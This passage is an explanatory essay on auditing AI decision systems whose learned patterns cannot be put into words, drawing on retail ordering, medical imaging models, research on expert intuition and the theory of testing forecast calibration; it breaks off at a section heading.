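# Auditing machine judgments that rest on tacit pattern knowledge humans lack

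## What tacit machine judgment is and what an audit can examine

Tacit machine judgment is decision-making by a computer system based on learned patterns that nobody, including the people who built the system, can fully put into words. In business, it mostly concerns decisions made thousands of times a day, such as how many units of a product to order, what to charge for it, and where to send it. An auditor wants to know whether these decisions are sound, but usually has no stated reasoning to examine.

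These systems are in ordinary commercial use. Consumer brands from Gap to Under Armour use AI tools to manage stock levels, recommend retail prices and decide when and how much to discount, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI tools help brands curb Black Friday deals, from clothes to skincare* (2026). That article, a Reuters story, relies largely on interviews with five firms that sell the tools and have an interest in making them sound popular, though a Gap spokesperson confirmed that the brand uses one for markdown decisions. The evidence for stock management is more direct. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026), written partly by Alibaba employees, describes a neural network that manages replenishment for every product the company sells on its Tmall shopping site, and cites published accounts of deep learning for inventory at Amazon and JD.com. *Artificial Intelligence and Operations*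 (Dai and Swaminathan, 2026) surveys similar uses in supplier selection and delivery routing. It also reports that results in real supply chains have been mixed, so wide use is poor evidence that the decisions are good.

### Knowledge that its owner cannot state

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) argued that people know many things they cannot tell. A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to say how, even if her theory of it is entirely wrong. Most people can pick a familiar face out of a thousand, but any description they gave of it would also fit many strangers. Polanyi's explanation was that a skilled person relies on particulars, such as small muscular movements or the set of the eyes, while attending to the whole they make up. Turning attention to the particulars tends to spoil the performance.

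Stating the rule does not help much either. To correct a given tilt, a cyclist must steer a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of tilt. Polanyi (1966) gives this formula in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* and points out that nobody learns to ride by memorizing it.

He also relied on a laboratory experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary showed people a series of nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when one of those syllables appeared, but they answered wrongly when asked which syllables those were. The psychologist Eriksen disputed the finding in 1956 but accepted it after surveying the whole field in 1960.

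Polanyi thought people could come to identify some of what they know tacitly. Motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill, and people could readily observe the shock syllables once an experimenter had pointed them out. He also thought tacit knowledge could pass from one person to another. Medical students learn to make out true shapes in a lung X-ray after weeks of struggle, although their teachers never manage to put the skill into words. Because people can learn tacit skills through practice, there is usually a second expert to consult about a human skill.

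### From many signals to one number

A policy is the rule that turns a situation into an action. In the system that Xie and colleagues describe, the situation includes the product's category, supplier, profit margin, delivery time and usual demand, along with upcoming promotions, the season, recent social media trends, current stock and incoming shipments. Software turns each of these into numbers. A neural network multiplies the numbers by weights, adds the results, passes the sums through simple functions and repeats this over several layers to produce one number, which determines how much to order.

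Engineers train the policy by running it through a simulation of past demand, penalising it for running short and for holding too much stock, and letting an algorithm adjust the weights to lower the penalty. No one enters a rule such as "order more before a holiday", though the finished weights may have that effect. Pricing tools work similarly. The vendors who spoke to Reuters feed in sales data, inventory levels, competitors' prices, weather and economic conditions, and their tools produce a price or a discount. One firm's tool recommended that a beauty brand cut a planned Black Friday discount from 40% to 30%. Routing tools select a vehicle or path.

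A neural network is only partly like Polanyi's cyclist. An engineer can print all of its weights, copy it, and run it a million times on inputs she chooses, which no one can do with a cyclist's nervous system. In that sense, nothing about the network is hidden. The weights exactly determine its decision, but a person can learn almost nothing from reading them.

### Why a decision goes unexplained

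The complaint that a system "cannot explain itself" can describe three different situations, and an auditor should find out which one applies.

Often the policy doesn't produce language. A network that decides how much to order, for example, outputs only a quantity. The explanation is then missing because of the output format, so its absence doesn't show how complicated the underlying pattern is. The weights may contain a fairly simple regularity that a patient engineer could recover and write down.

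Other decisions depend on too many small cues to list. Each cue changes the output slightly, by an amount that depends on the other cues. A full explanation would be about as long as the network itself, and a short one would leave out most of what produced the decision. Adding a text generator to the system would not help, because it could not make the full explanation any shorter.

Finally, a system may give a reason that is not the cause of its judgment. Lazarus's subjects answered the question sincerely and named the wrong syllables. A language model could likewise recommend a price and justify it with a plausible paragraph that had no bearing on the number. This is the worst of the three cases for an audit, because a fluent wrong reason tends to end the checks that a missing reason would prompt. The problem is harder still when nobody can verify the answer by other means, which AI safety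 researchers discuss as inaccessible information.

### Patterns that doctors could not see

A sceptic might suspect that the "too many small cues" explanation is an excuse for poor engineering. Medical imaging is a good place to test this, because the correct answers are recorded and specialists have studied the same kinds of image for generations.

Ophthalmologists have examined living retinas since the mid-nineteenth century without finding a difference they could use to tell men's from women's. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) describes a model trained on photographs from 84,743 people that reached an AUROC of 0.93. AUROC, or AUC, is the probability that a model scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An earlier model by Poplin and colleagues,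 with about ten times as many images, had reached 0.97. A statistical model built on features chosen by humans reached 0.78, though on only 111 images. For one test photograph, the deep learning model's prediction contradicted the recorded sex but matched the person's genetic sex. This is a single case, but it shows that grading such systems against human records can count a correct answer as an error.

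Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, a task that radiologists had thought almost impossible. The models reached AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99. The team then tested possible explanations. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build together gave at most 0.65. Removing the bone density information made little difference. The models could still predict race after filtering left no anatomy a person could make out, and in most cases one ninth of the image worked nearly as well as the whole. The team could not identify any feature of the images that accounted for the performance.

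Researchers have since recovered part of the retinal pattern. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) studied visualisations of a trained network, wrote down 14 guesses about what distinguishes male from female eyes, and tested them on fresh images. Nine held up, and five of those held up again on new data. Male eyes had longer and more branched blood vessels, for example, and a darker area around the optic disc. The team then taught the features to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 non-experts. Both groups' scores rose from about 50% to about 66%, according to Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024), so the specialists' training had given them no advantage. Some of this knowledge could therefore be put into words and taught, but much of it has not been. In March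 2026, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still described the specific features as elusive, even with heat maps. Heat maps mark where in the picture a model's answer came from, but they do not settle which feature in that place mattered, as Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) caution in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*.

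A count of how many pixels in an X-ray have each shade of grey is enough to predict race to some degree, and technical settings such as the patient's position contribute a good deal. Sutariya and Petersen (2026) recount these findings in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, drawing on earlier work that includes *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024). Some of what looked like hidden biology may therefore come from hospital routine, but probably not all of it, because Gichoya and colleagues found that the signal held up in models trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment. Still, a pattern can be real, predictive and invisible to experts while being partly a by-product of how somebody collected the data, and such a pattern may vanish when the routine changes.

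### Why redoing the work fails

Much ordinary auditing relies on re-performance, in which a competent person redoes the work and compares results. SuperfastCPA's *AUD CPA Exam* describes it to trainee accountants as the auditor's independent execution of a procedure or control. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on audit evidence, lists it among the procedures for obtaining evidence. If the auditor's figure for a depreciation charge matches the company's, that is good evidence that the company calculated it properly.

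Re-performance does not require the original worker to explain anything. A second radiologist can reread a scan even if neither doctor can say how she recognises a tumour, because both have the same tacit skill. The technique fails when no human shares the machine's skill. Before Delavari's team taught them what to look for, a panel of ophthalmologists asked to audit the retinal model would have done no better than chance.

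In business the failure is less obvious, because a human can always produce some number. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) describes a petrol station manager whose pricing software recommends $5.10 a gallon. The station around the corner charges $4.80, and the manager's rule of thumb is to charge no more than $5.00. The software may have detected a rise in demand that the manager missed. Or it may lack the competitor's price, assume the wrong relation between price and demand, or be using corrupted data. Any of these could explain the ten-cent gap, so the manager learns very little from it about which method is right.

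An auditor can rerun the same policy on the same inputs to confirm that the company used the version and data it claims to have used. But the rerun will repeat any mistake the policy made.

In August, the IAASB (2026), the board that writes the international auditing standards, opened a consultation on revising three of its rules on evidence. *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* includes a new definition of audit evidence for the digital environment and puts more weight on the purpose of each procedure. The drafts concern the audit of financial accounts, but the emphasis on purpose is also useful for auditing machine judgments. An auditor redoes a decision to find out whether it was a good one, and there are other ways to find that out.

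### What remains open to examination

The most obvious thing an audit can examine is outcomes. Korot and colleagues tested their model on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, and accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%. The drop was concentrated in cases where the centre of the retina was diseased, with accuracy of 69.4%, compared with 85.4% where it was healthy. The test therefore showed when to distrust the model without requiring anyone to know how it worked. Outcome records can be incomplete, however. When a shop sells out, the sales record does not show how many more customers would have bought, so Alibaba has to estimate the missing demand.

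An auditor can also vary the inputs and see how the output changes. Gichoya and colleagues did this when they blurred, cropped or filtered X-rays. To test an ordering policy, an auditor might lengthen the delivery time or remove a promotion, keep everything else the same, and check that the order size changes in a sensible direction and by a sensible amount.

An audit can also examine a model's internal workings, though this usually yields only partial evidence. Sutariya and Petersen froze networks they had trained to diagnose disease, then trained a small classifier to predict race from the networks' internal representations. The classifier reached an AUROC of about 0.64, well below that of models trained directly to predict race. Cropping the images to the lungs lowered its AUROC on outside data from 0.623 to 0.593 and barely affected diagnostic performance. But as both researchers stress,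 finding information inside a network does not prove that the network's diagnoses depend on it.

A policy can do exactly what its owner wants and still harm customers, suppliers or competition. The vendors who spoke to Reuters said their tools often show that brands can discount less without losing demand. Smaller discounts benefit the brand but raise the price shoppers pay, which an audit limited to the company's own profit would miss.

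### An order that is right and usually too large

Outcomes often mislead people, though they seem the easiest of these to read. Suppose a shop must choose how much to order for a season and can order only once. Each unit of unmet demand costs it 6 in lost profit, and each unsold unit costs 2.

Consider adding one more unit to an order of size q, and write F(q) for the probability that demand turns out to be q or less. If demand exceeds q, the extra unit saves 6. Otherwise it costs 2. The expected gain is 6 × (1 − F(q)) − 2 × F(q), and it pays to keep adding units until this reaches zero, which happens when

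F(q) = 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75.

So the best order is the 75% quantile of demand, the level that demand will stay at or below three times in four. If demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 100 and 200 units, the shop should order 175. Shortages and leftovers then cost it 75 on average, compared with 100 if it orders the average demand of 150.

A perfect policy therefore overstocks about three times in four. It also runs out about one time in four, and some customer or store manager will then complain. Neither event is evidence of a fault. A worse policy that always orders the 90% quantile, here 190 units, has an average cost of 84 and overstocks nine times in ten. A single overstocked product is only 1.2 times as likely under the worse policy as under the perfect one, so it is very weak evidence that the policy is the worse one.

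The two policies are easier to tell apart over many orders. Over 20 orders, the perfect policy overstocks about 15 times and the worse one about 18, a difference that luck can easily produce. Over 400 orders, the expected counts are 300 and 360, and the perfect policy's count will rarely differ from 300 by more than about 17. This calculation treats the orders as independent, which they seldom are. One cold summer spoils the forecast for every brand of ice cream at once, so 400 orders from that summer provide far less evidence than 400 independent orders would.

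An auditor also needs to know the relative costs of shortages and leftovers. If a shortage costs 18 and a leftover costs 2, the right policy is to order at the 18/20, or 90%, quantile of demand. An auditor who assumed the two costs were equal would expect leftovers only half the time and would wrongly report that policy for over-ordering. Xie and colleagues write that companies find these costs hard to quantify, particularly because unmet demand goes unobserved. Alibaba instead tracks the share of days on which a product runs out and the time that stock sits unsold. How to weigh those two measures is a business choice, so the auditor has to get the weights from the company before counting anything. The auditor should then judge a large number of decisions, across enough products and seasons that one bad summer doesn't determine the result.

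## When unexplained judgments deserve trust, according to research on expert intuition

Outcomes take time to collect, so a company usually has to decide whether to rely on a system before it has many of them. Psychologists faced a similar problem with human experts who could not explain their judgments. For much of their careers, Gary Klein documented skilled intuition and Daniel Kahneman ran experiments in which intuition went wrong. They spent several years trying to pin down their disagreement, and *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that they agreed on most of what mattered, including a way to assess an expert's intuition without asking the expert to explain it.

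### Fire officers who considered one option

Klein's best-known evidence comes from fire officers. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 firefighters with an average of 23 years' experience, each about a difficult and unusual incident. The interviews covered 156 points at which an officer could have acted differently. The team found signs that officers had compared options at fewer than 12% of these points. At more than 80%, the officers had recognised both a familiar type of situation and a typical response to it.

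Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. Recognition supplies one plausible action, and the officer imagines carrying it out to see whether it would work in this building. She gives the order if it would, adjusts the action if it has a flaw, and considers the next most plausible action if she can't easily fix it. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025) adds that she may also reassess the situation when an imagined action fails. She stops at the first action that works, so she never has to rank the alternatives.

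The interviews are limited as evidence because they relied on the officers' memories. The researchers also had to infer many of the decision points, since the officers rarely saw themselves as choosing between options. The interviewers did look first for signs of deliberate comparison, which makes it less likely that they led officers to a desired answer. For an auditor, the main limit is that the study describes how the officers decided, not how often they were right. Researchers in Klein's tradition mostly rely on the opinions of colleagues to identify experts.

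Another case Kahneman and Klein describe comes closer to a check on accuracy. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect infants developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. Researchers questioned them about specific incidents and drew out a set of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which were then used in a training programme. Delavari's team later did something similar, but drew the cues from a machine, the retinal network.

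### Clinicians beaten by a model of themselves

Kahneman's scepticism began in the Israeli army in the 1950s, where he assessed candidates for officer training. He felt he knew each candidate and could tell how well they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still had this feeling with each new candidate, which he called the illusion of validity.

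At about that time, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed some 20 studies that compared forecasts by clinicians with forecasts by simple statistical formulas. The formulas did better almost every time, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. A 2000 review of 136 such studies found a less consistent advantage. The formulas did better in 63, the clinicians in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference.

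An experiment by Lewis Goldberg in 1970 helps explain why the formulas did so well. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Write one clinician's judgment as

J = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₁x₁₁ + e,

where the x's are the patient's scores on 11 scales, the w's are the weights that the clinician seems to put on them, and e is whatever the weights leave unexplained. Goldberg estimated the weights for each clinician and used them, without e, to judge new patients. This formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. If e had mostly been insight into individual patients, dropping it would have made the judgments worse. Kahneman and Klein conclude that e was largely noise, and that inconsistency had been costing the clinicians a good deal of accuracy.

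### The joint conclusion

Kahneman and Klein adopt a definition from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who held that intuition is simply recognition. A cue in the situation brings stored information to mind, and that information provides the answer. Such a judgment is skilled only if the environment contains valid cues, which are things a person could observe that have a stable relationship to what happens next. The judge must also have had enough practice, with rapid and clear feedback, to learn those cues, though she does not need to be able to name them.

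A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses, so a fire officer has something to learn. But if public information could predict a share price, traders would already have used it and moved the price. A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker meets the first condition because good play reliably improves a player's chances, even though she still loses many hands.

Both men reject felt confidence as evidence of accuracy. Confidence depends largely on how well the pieces of information fit together, and flimsy, repetitive evidence can fit together very well. Larrick and Feiler (2015) write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that people who are 90% confident in a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time. Weather forecasters are an exception. When they gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. They make a forecast every day and find out within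 a day whether they were right. Auditors should likewise base their trust in a machine's stated probability on its measured calibration, not on how high the number is.

Kahneman and Klein still disagree about decisions that fall between these extremes. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein said that most corporate decisions involve less than high regularity but far more than stock picking does, so executives should treat their intuitions as useful data and then examine them. Kahneman was more wary, especially of problems that are unique or nearly so. Their disagreement therefore matters more for a decision about a new warehouse than for a daily inventory order.

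### Kind and wicked environments

A good track record can be misleading. In the early twentieth century, a doctor in a New York hospital became known for spotting typhoid very early. He felt each patient's tongue, predicted the disease, and was always right. But he did not wash his hands between patients, so he was spreading typhoid from one to the next. An audit that only compared his predictions with outcomes would have found no errors.

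The psychologist Robin Hogarth used this story to introduce what he called wicked learning environments, in which feedback is missing, poor or misleading. In a kind environment, feedback is plentiful and accurate. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) defines the idea more precisely. An environment is kind if the setting in which someone learns matches the setting in which she applies what she learned, apart from random error.

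They illustrate the mismatches with a manager who uses a test to choose job applicants. She may never see how low scorers would have performed, because she didn't hire them. The local university may have lowered its standards, so the applicants are no longer like those she learned from. The people she hired may have done well because they had excellent mentors. Or she may be relying on something unrelated to performance, such as appearance.

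Random error matters less as cases accumulate, but that may not be true of these mismatches. A manager who hires another thousand high scorers still learns nothing about low scorers. For the same reason, a company cannot answer every doubt about a system by pointing to the size of its training data. Hogarth and colleagues call a kind environment necessary for accurate intuition, but it does not guarantee skill. An auditor can therefore use this condition more safely to rule out trust than to establish it.

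### Trades with and without real expertise

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers had paid too little attention to the tasks experts perform and had generalised from the experts they happened to study. Those who studied decisions had mostly looked at experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and found that they performed poorly, while those who studied thinking had mostly looked at experts on stable subjects, such as physicists, and found that they performed impressively.

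His review found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, grain inspectors and insurance analysts, among others. It found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. The first group more often had predictable outcomes, good feedback and subjects that don't change while the expert examines them.

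Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill fractionated expertise and think it is normal among professionals. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. A financial analyst may judge a company's commercial prospects well but be unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced. Weather forecasters' accuracy also varies with what they are predicting. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* lists a study of four forecasters, two of them students, whose temperature forecasts had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual temperatures. For rain and snow, the correlation was 0.71 to 0.74. In another study, with different forecasters, it was only 0.43 for hail.

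Whether a profession meets the conditions needs to be checked. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which proposes using human experts to evaluate AI, suggests that important tasks in intelligence analysis and legal reasoning may meet them. But intelligence analysts and court judges were both on Shanteau's list of poor performers. Some of their tasks may well be learnable, though someone would have to show which ones. An ordering system also needs to be checked for each kind of product, because a good record on tinned soup is weak evidence that it will order Halloween costumes well.

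### How far the comparison holds for machines

A trained system can practice far more than any person. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that it takes 10,000 hours to become a chess master, while Alibaba's engineers can run an ordering network through simulated seasons as often as their computers allow. *Bongard* (2026), a paper on training machine intuition, cites neural networks that play chess at grandmaster level without searching through future moves. But chess is a very kind environment, with fixed rules and a clear result.

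A fixed network is also consistent, the advantage Goldberg's formulas had over his clinicians. Language models, however, often vary their answers. *Kahneman a chatbot* (Nič, 2026) recounts a 2023 interview in which Kahneman said that ChatGPT does not give exactly the same answer twice but is still much less noisy than people.

These advantages loosen the first condition. People tend to miss weak cues or apply them unevenly, and Kahneman and Klein accept that an algorithm can beat them where cues are weak, though with limited accuracy. They thought it unlikely that an algorithm would find strong cues that experienced people had missed. The retinal networks are a weaker counterexample than they look, because ophthalmologists normally know a patient's sex and so had little reason to practise telling male eyes from female ones. They improved with teaching, as we would expect from the second condition.

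More practice doesn't help if it teaches the wrong thing. Faint traces of hospital routine helped networks predict race from chest X-rays. A human radiologist would probably never pick up those traces, but a network trained on many thousands of images can, and this sensitivity to weak cues also makes it more likely to learn a shortcut.

A system can also shape the data it learns from, as the typhoid doctor did. If an ordering system predicts that a product will sell badly, it orders only a few units. Shops may then give the product a poor place on the shelf, so it sells badly. When engineers retrain the system on those sales, they strengthen the original mistake.

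Unfamiliar cases are a problem for people too. Klein regards the ability to notice that a situation is strange as a mark of real expertise. Kahneman focuses more on professionals who stay confident beyond the limits of their skill. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) argues that experts can be more prone to this than novices, because their quick, strong responses make checking feel unnecessary. A basic ordering network does no checking. It returns a quantity for a product unlike anything in its training data, just as it does for a familiar one. It recognizes patterns, as the fire officer does, but has no equivalent of her mental simulation unless an engineer adds a step that tests the order or flags unusual inputs.

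Kahneman and Klein also list five conditions an algorithm must meet before it can replace human judgment: an adequate set of variables, a reliable and measurable target, a body of similar cases, benefits that justify the cost, and little chance that changing conditions will make it obsolete. Neural networks make the first condition easier to meet because they can use hundreds of variables, but they must still meet the others.

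### Five decisions compared

The conditions give very different results for different decisions within the same company. The ratings below are inferences from the conditions, and a company's products or market could change them.

| Decision | Regularity of the environment | Speed of feedback | Distortion by the system's own action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering a fast-selling product | High in normal times | Days or weeks | Moderate |
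| Buying a new fashion line | Moderate for a category, low for a single style | Months | High |
| Marking down old stock | Moderate | Days or weeks | High |
| Pricing against rivals who respond | Low or shifting | Days for sales, longer for rivals' responses | Very high |
| Siting a warehouse | High for delivery times, low for distant demand | Years | High |

**Reordering a fast-selling product** is the strongest case for trust. Demand for milk or batteries follows weekly and yearly patterns, and Hogarth and colleagues note that even a changing environment can be kind if people can learn how it changes. A chain that reorders 1,000 products every week gets 52,000 results a year, though many will rise and fall together. The main distortion is that sales records leave out unmet demand. Larrick and Feiler report that people who learn from such records underestimate average demand, even with training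 and an incentive to be accurate. A machine trained on uncorrected sales records would make the same mistake.

**Buying a new fashion line** offers much less to learn from. A retailer may learn from past seasons how sizes sell or how many coats a cold region buys, but it learns little about whether shoppers will like a particular new coat. It gets one main result per season, and tastes may have changed by then. It also learns only about the lines it bought, just as the manager learned only about the people she hired. If it gives its favourites the best window displays, their sales will partly reflect the displays. An auditor might reasonably trust how the system divides an order between sizes but doubt its choice of styles.

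**Marking down old stock** gives quick feedback that is easy to misread. Suppose one coat sells 100 units a week at full price, while another sells only 20. The shop discounts the second coat, and its sales double to 40. A system that simply compared the discounted coat's 40 sales with the full-price coat's 100 would learn that discounts reduce sales. The records also show sales only at the price the shop charged. If the beauty brand that considered a 40% discount went with the recommended 30%, it would never see how many units it would have sold at 40%. Some effects, such as customers learning to wait for the sale, take longer to appear.

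**Pricing against rivals who respond** gives fast feedback, but the rivals' responses change which price is best. Suppose a shop buys a product for 6 and sells 100 units a week at 10, for a profit of 400. It cuts the price to 9, and in the first week it sells 140 units and makes 420. Then a rival matches the new price, sales fall to 110, and profit drops to 330. A system that judged each price by its first week's profit would have wrongly preferred 9 to 10.

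*Why Code, Why Now* (2026), a paper on the limits of machine learning, classes such cases as adversarial feedback, because the target may shift in response to what the learner does. Standard guarantees that a system will learn from enough data assume independent samples from an unchanging source, and a market with responsive rivals meets neither condition. Kahneman and Klein count poker as an environment in which people can become skilled, even though opponents respond there too. But poker's rules stay fixed, and each hand ends with a clear result. A petrol station may face a similarly learnable pattern if its neighbour always matches its price within a day, at least until the neighbour changes its software. Even where people can learn the pattern, their skill may bring no lasting advantage. Larrick and Feiler describe competitive markets as an arms race in which everyone acquires expertise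 just to keep up.

A system gets very little useful practice at choosing warehouse sites. A company makes few such decisions, waits years for the results, and never sees what would have happened at the sites it rejected. The warehouse may also create some of the demand that seems to justify it, because faster delivery attracts customers.

Suppose the company could eventually learn which of two sites was better, which is a generous assumption, and that its system picks the better one 70% of the time. An auditor willing to accept a 5% risk of mistaking a coin toss for skill would need about 37 decisions to have an 80% chance of telling the system from a coin toss. At two warehouses a year, that would take more than 18 years. A good record over fewer decisions can easily be due to luck. If 32 companies each made five such choices by coin toss, on average one would get all five right.

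But siting also illustrates fractionated expertise. Much of the decision depends on how long lorries take to reach customers, which the company can check this week against its delivery records. The rest depends on where customers will be in ten years, and no record of past sitings is likely to be long enough to show that a system can predict that.

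## Checking stated confidence against outcomes

If a system gives probabilities with its forecasts, an auditor can compare those probabilities with what happened without knowing how the system arrived at them. The comparison requires a long record of forecasts and outcomes. A system that forecasts weekly demand for thousands of products has one within months, but a system that chooses two warehouse sites a year may never build up a useful record.

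Probability forecasts are calibrated if events happen as often as the forecaster said they would. If a system gives each of many products a 30% chance of selling out, about 30% of them should sell out, and the same should hold for every other percentage the system uses.

Ordering systems often produce quantile forecasts instead. A 90% quantile is calibrated if demand stays at or below it 90% of the time. *t₀* (2026), a paper on a new forecasting model, points out that a buyer who always stocks up to that level should expect to run short one time in ten, whatever the product.

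Even a policy that outputs only a quantity may imply a probability. For the shop that could order only once, with costs of 6 per unit short and 2 per unit left over, the best order was the 75% quantile of demand, so demand should exceed a good policy's orders about a quarter of the time. When unsold stock carries over to the next week, the auditor has to compare demand with all the stock available, and the right quantile also depends on storage costs.

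### Calibration is not skill

A reliability diagram is the usual way to plot calibration. The auditor groups forecasts by their stated probability and plots each group's probability on the horizontal axis against the share of events that happened on the vertical axis. A calibrated system's points lie near the diagonal. If the points form a flatter line, the forecasts are too extreme. For example, events forecast at 10% happen 20% of the time, and events forecast at 90% happen 80% of the time.

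The measured calibration can depend on how the auditor groups the forecasts, because wide groups average out errors and narrow ones contain too few cases to give reliable frequencies. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) proposes a method that sets the groups automatically. It sorts the forecasts and merges neighbours wherever the observed frequency falls as the forecast rises.

A calibration diagram can look perfect even when the system is useless. Suppose half of a shop's products sell out 10% of the time and the other half 50%, so the overall rate is 30%. One system predicts 30% for every product. Another correctly predicts 10% for the first half and 50% for the second. Both are calibrated, but only the second helps a manager decide what to reorder.

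The Brier score tells them apart. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't, so lower is better. The first system scores

0.3 × (0.3 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.3 − 0)² = 0.21.

The second scores 0.09 on the first half of the products and 0.25 on the other half, an average of 0.17. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 where such a difference comes from:

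Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between each forecast and how often the event happened when the system gave that forecast. Despite the name, a lower value is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between those group frequencies and the overall frequency, so it is higher when a system separates risky products from safe ones. Uncertainty depends only on the overall frequency, and here it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The system that always forecasts 30% and the better system both have a reliability of zero, but the first has a resolution of zero and the second has a resolution of 0.04.

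A third system assigns 0% to the first half of the products and 60% to the second. It is miscalibrated and scores 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.18, which is still better than the score from always assigning 30%. Its miscalibration is easy to correct by reading 0% as 10% and 60% as 50%. Relabelling can't improve the score of the system that always assigns 30%, because that system doesn't separate the products.

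Quantile forecasts need a different score, the pinball loss. For a forecast q at level τ and actual demand y, the loss is

τ × (y − q) if demand exceeds the forecast, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) otherwise.

At the 75% level, each unit of shortage adds 0.75 to the pinball loss and each leftover unit adds 0.25. These weights are the shop's costs of 6 and 2 divided by 8, so a lower pinball loss means a lower cost for the shop. Ordering 175 units every season cost that shop 75 on average. Suppose half of its seasons are quiet, with demand between 100 and 150, and half are busy, with demand between 150 and 200. A system that can tell which is coming would order 137.5 units for a quiet season and 187.5 for a busy one, cutting the average cost to 37.5. Demand exceeds the order a quarter of the time under either system, so a coverage count would be the same for both.

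### Passing the test with no knowledge

A forecaster who always says 30% at least needs to know the overall stockout rate. Foster and Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing even that. Over a long enough run, someone who knows nothing about the weather can issue calibrated forecasts of rain, whatever the weather does. She has to choose some forecasts at random, because if she followed a fixed rule, an opponent who controlled the weather could make it rain whenever she said less than 50% and keep it dry otherwise.

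Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a short proof that treats forecasting as a game against this opponent. If the forecaster knows the odds her opponent will use each day, she can announce them, rounded to one of a fixed list of percentages, and her forecasts will be calibrated to within the rounding. The minimax theorem of game theory then implies that some random strategy lets her do just as well without knowing the odds.

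In one simple strategy of this kind, the forecaster keeps a tally of how often it rains after each percentage she uses. She looks for two neighbouring percentages where it has rained more often than forecast after the lower one and less often than forecast after the higher one. She then picks between them at random, with odds that offset the two errors. Nobody is likely to build a demand forecaster this way on purpose, but software that raises its quantiles after each miss and lowers them after each hit can also produce a good calibration record with little knowledge.

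An auditor can make the test harder by checking the forecasts separately on particular groups of cases. Suppose the weather alternates between two wet days and two dry days, and a forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every day. She passes when the auditor checks all days together, only odd days or only even days, but fails on days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains. But Foster and Vohra also report that for any list of such checks drawn up in advance, some forecasting scheme passes them all in the long run.

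The economist Alvaro Sandroni proved a broader result about tests that give a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would very likely pass such a test, someone who knows only how the test works can pass it with the same probability. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test that a forecaster can't pass just by knowing how it works, but Sandroni's theorem implies that no test of that kind can be guaranteed to give a verdict by a fixed date.

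An audit should test more than calibration. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone. A forecaster can always reduce the calibration part of the score to zero, but can reduce the rest only by sorting days into groups in which the event happens at different rates.

Comparison with a second forecaster also helps. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) considers occasions when one forecaster says 40% and another says 30%. The event can't happen at both rates on those occasions, so if the two keep disagreeing, at least one must fail. The paper proves that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities always passes this test, while an ignorant rival fails for almost every process that could be generating the data. *Comparative testing of experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein) shows that a simple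 test can identify the informed one of two experts within a fixed time. A company usually has no forecaster who knows the true probabilities, but it can compare the network with a simple baseline, such as last year's sales for the same week. If the network can't beat that baseline, its calibration is of little use.

Calibration still has value for whoever acts on the forecasts. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) prove that calibration is equivalent to having no regret when taking the best action for each forecast, whatever the costs. A manager who acted this way on calibrated forecasts could not have done better on average with a blanket change, such as treating every 30% as a 50%. Calibrated regret, a measure for pricing systems, applies a similar idea to the prices a seller has charged.

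### How many misses are too many

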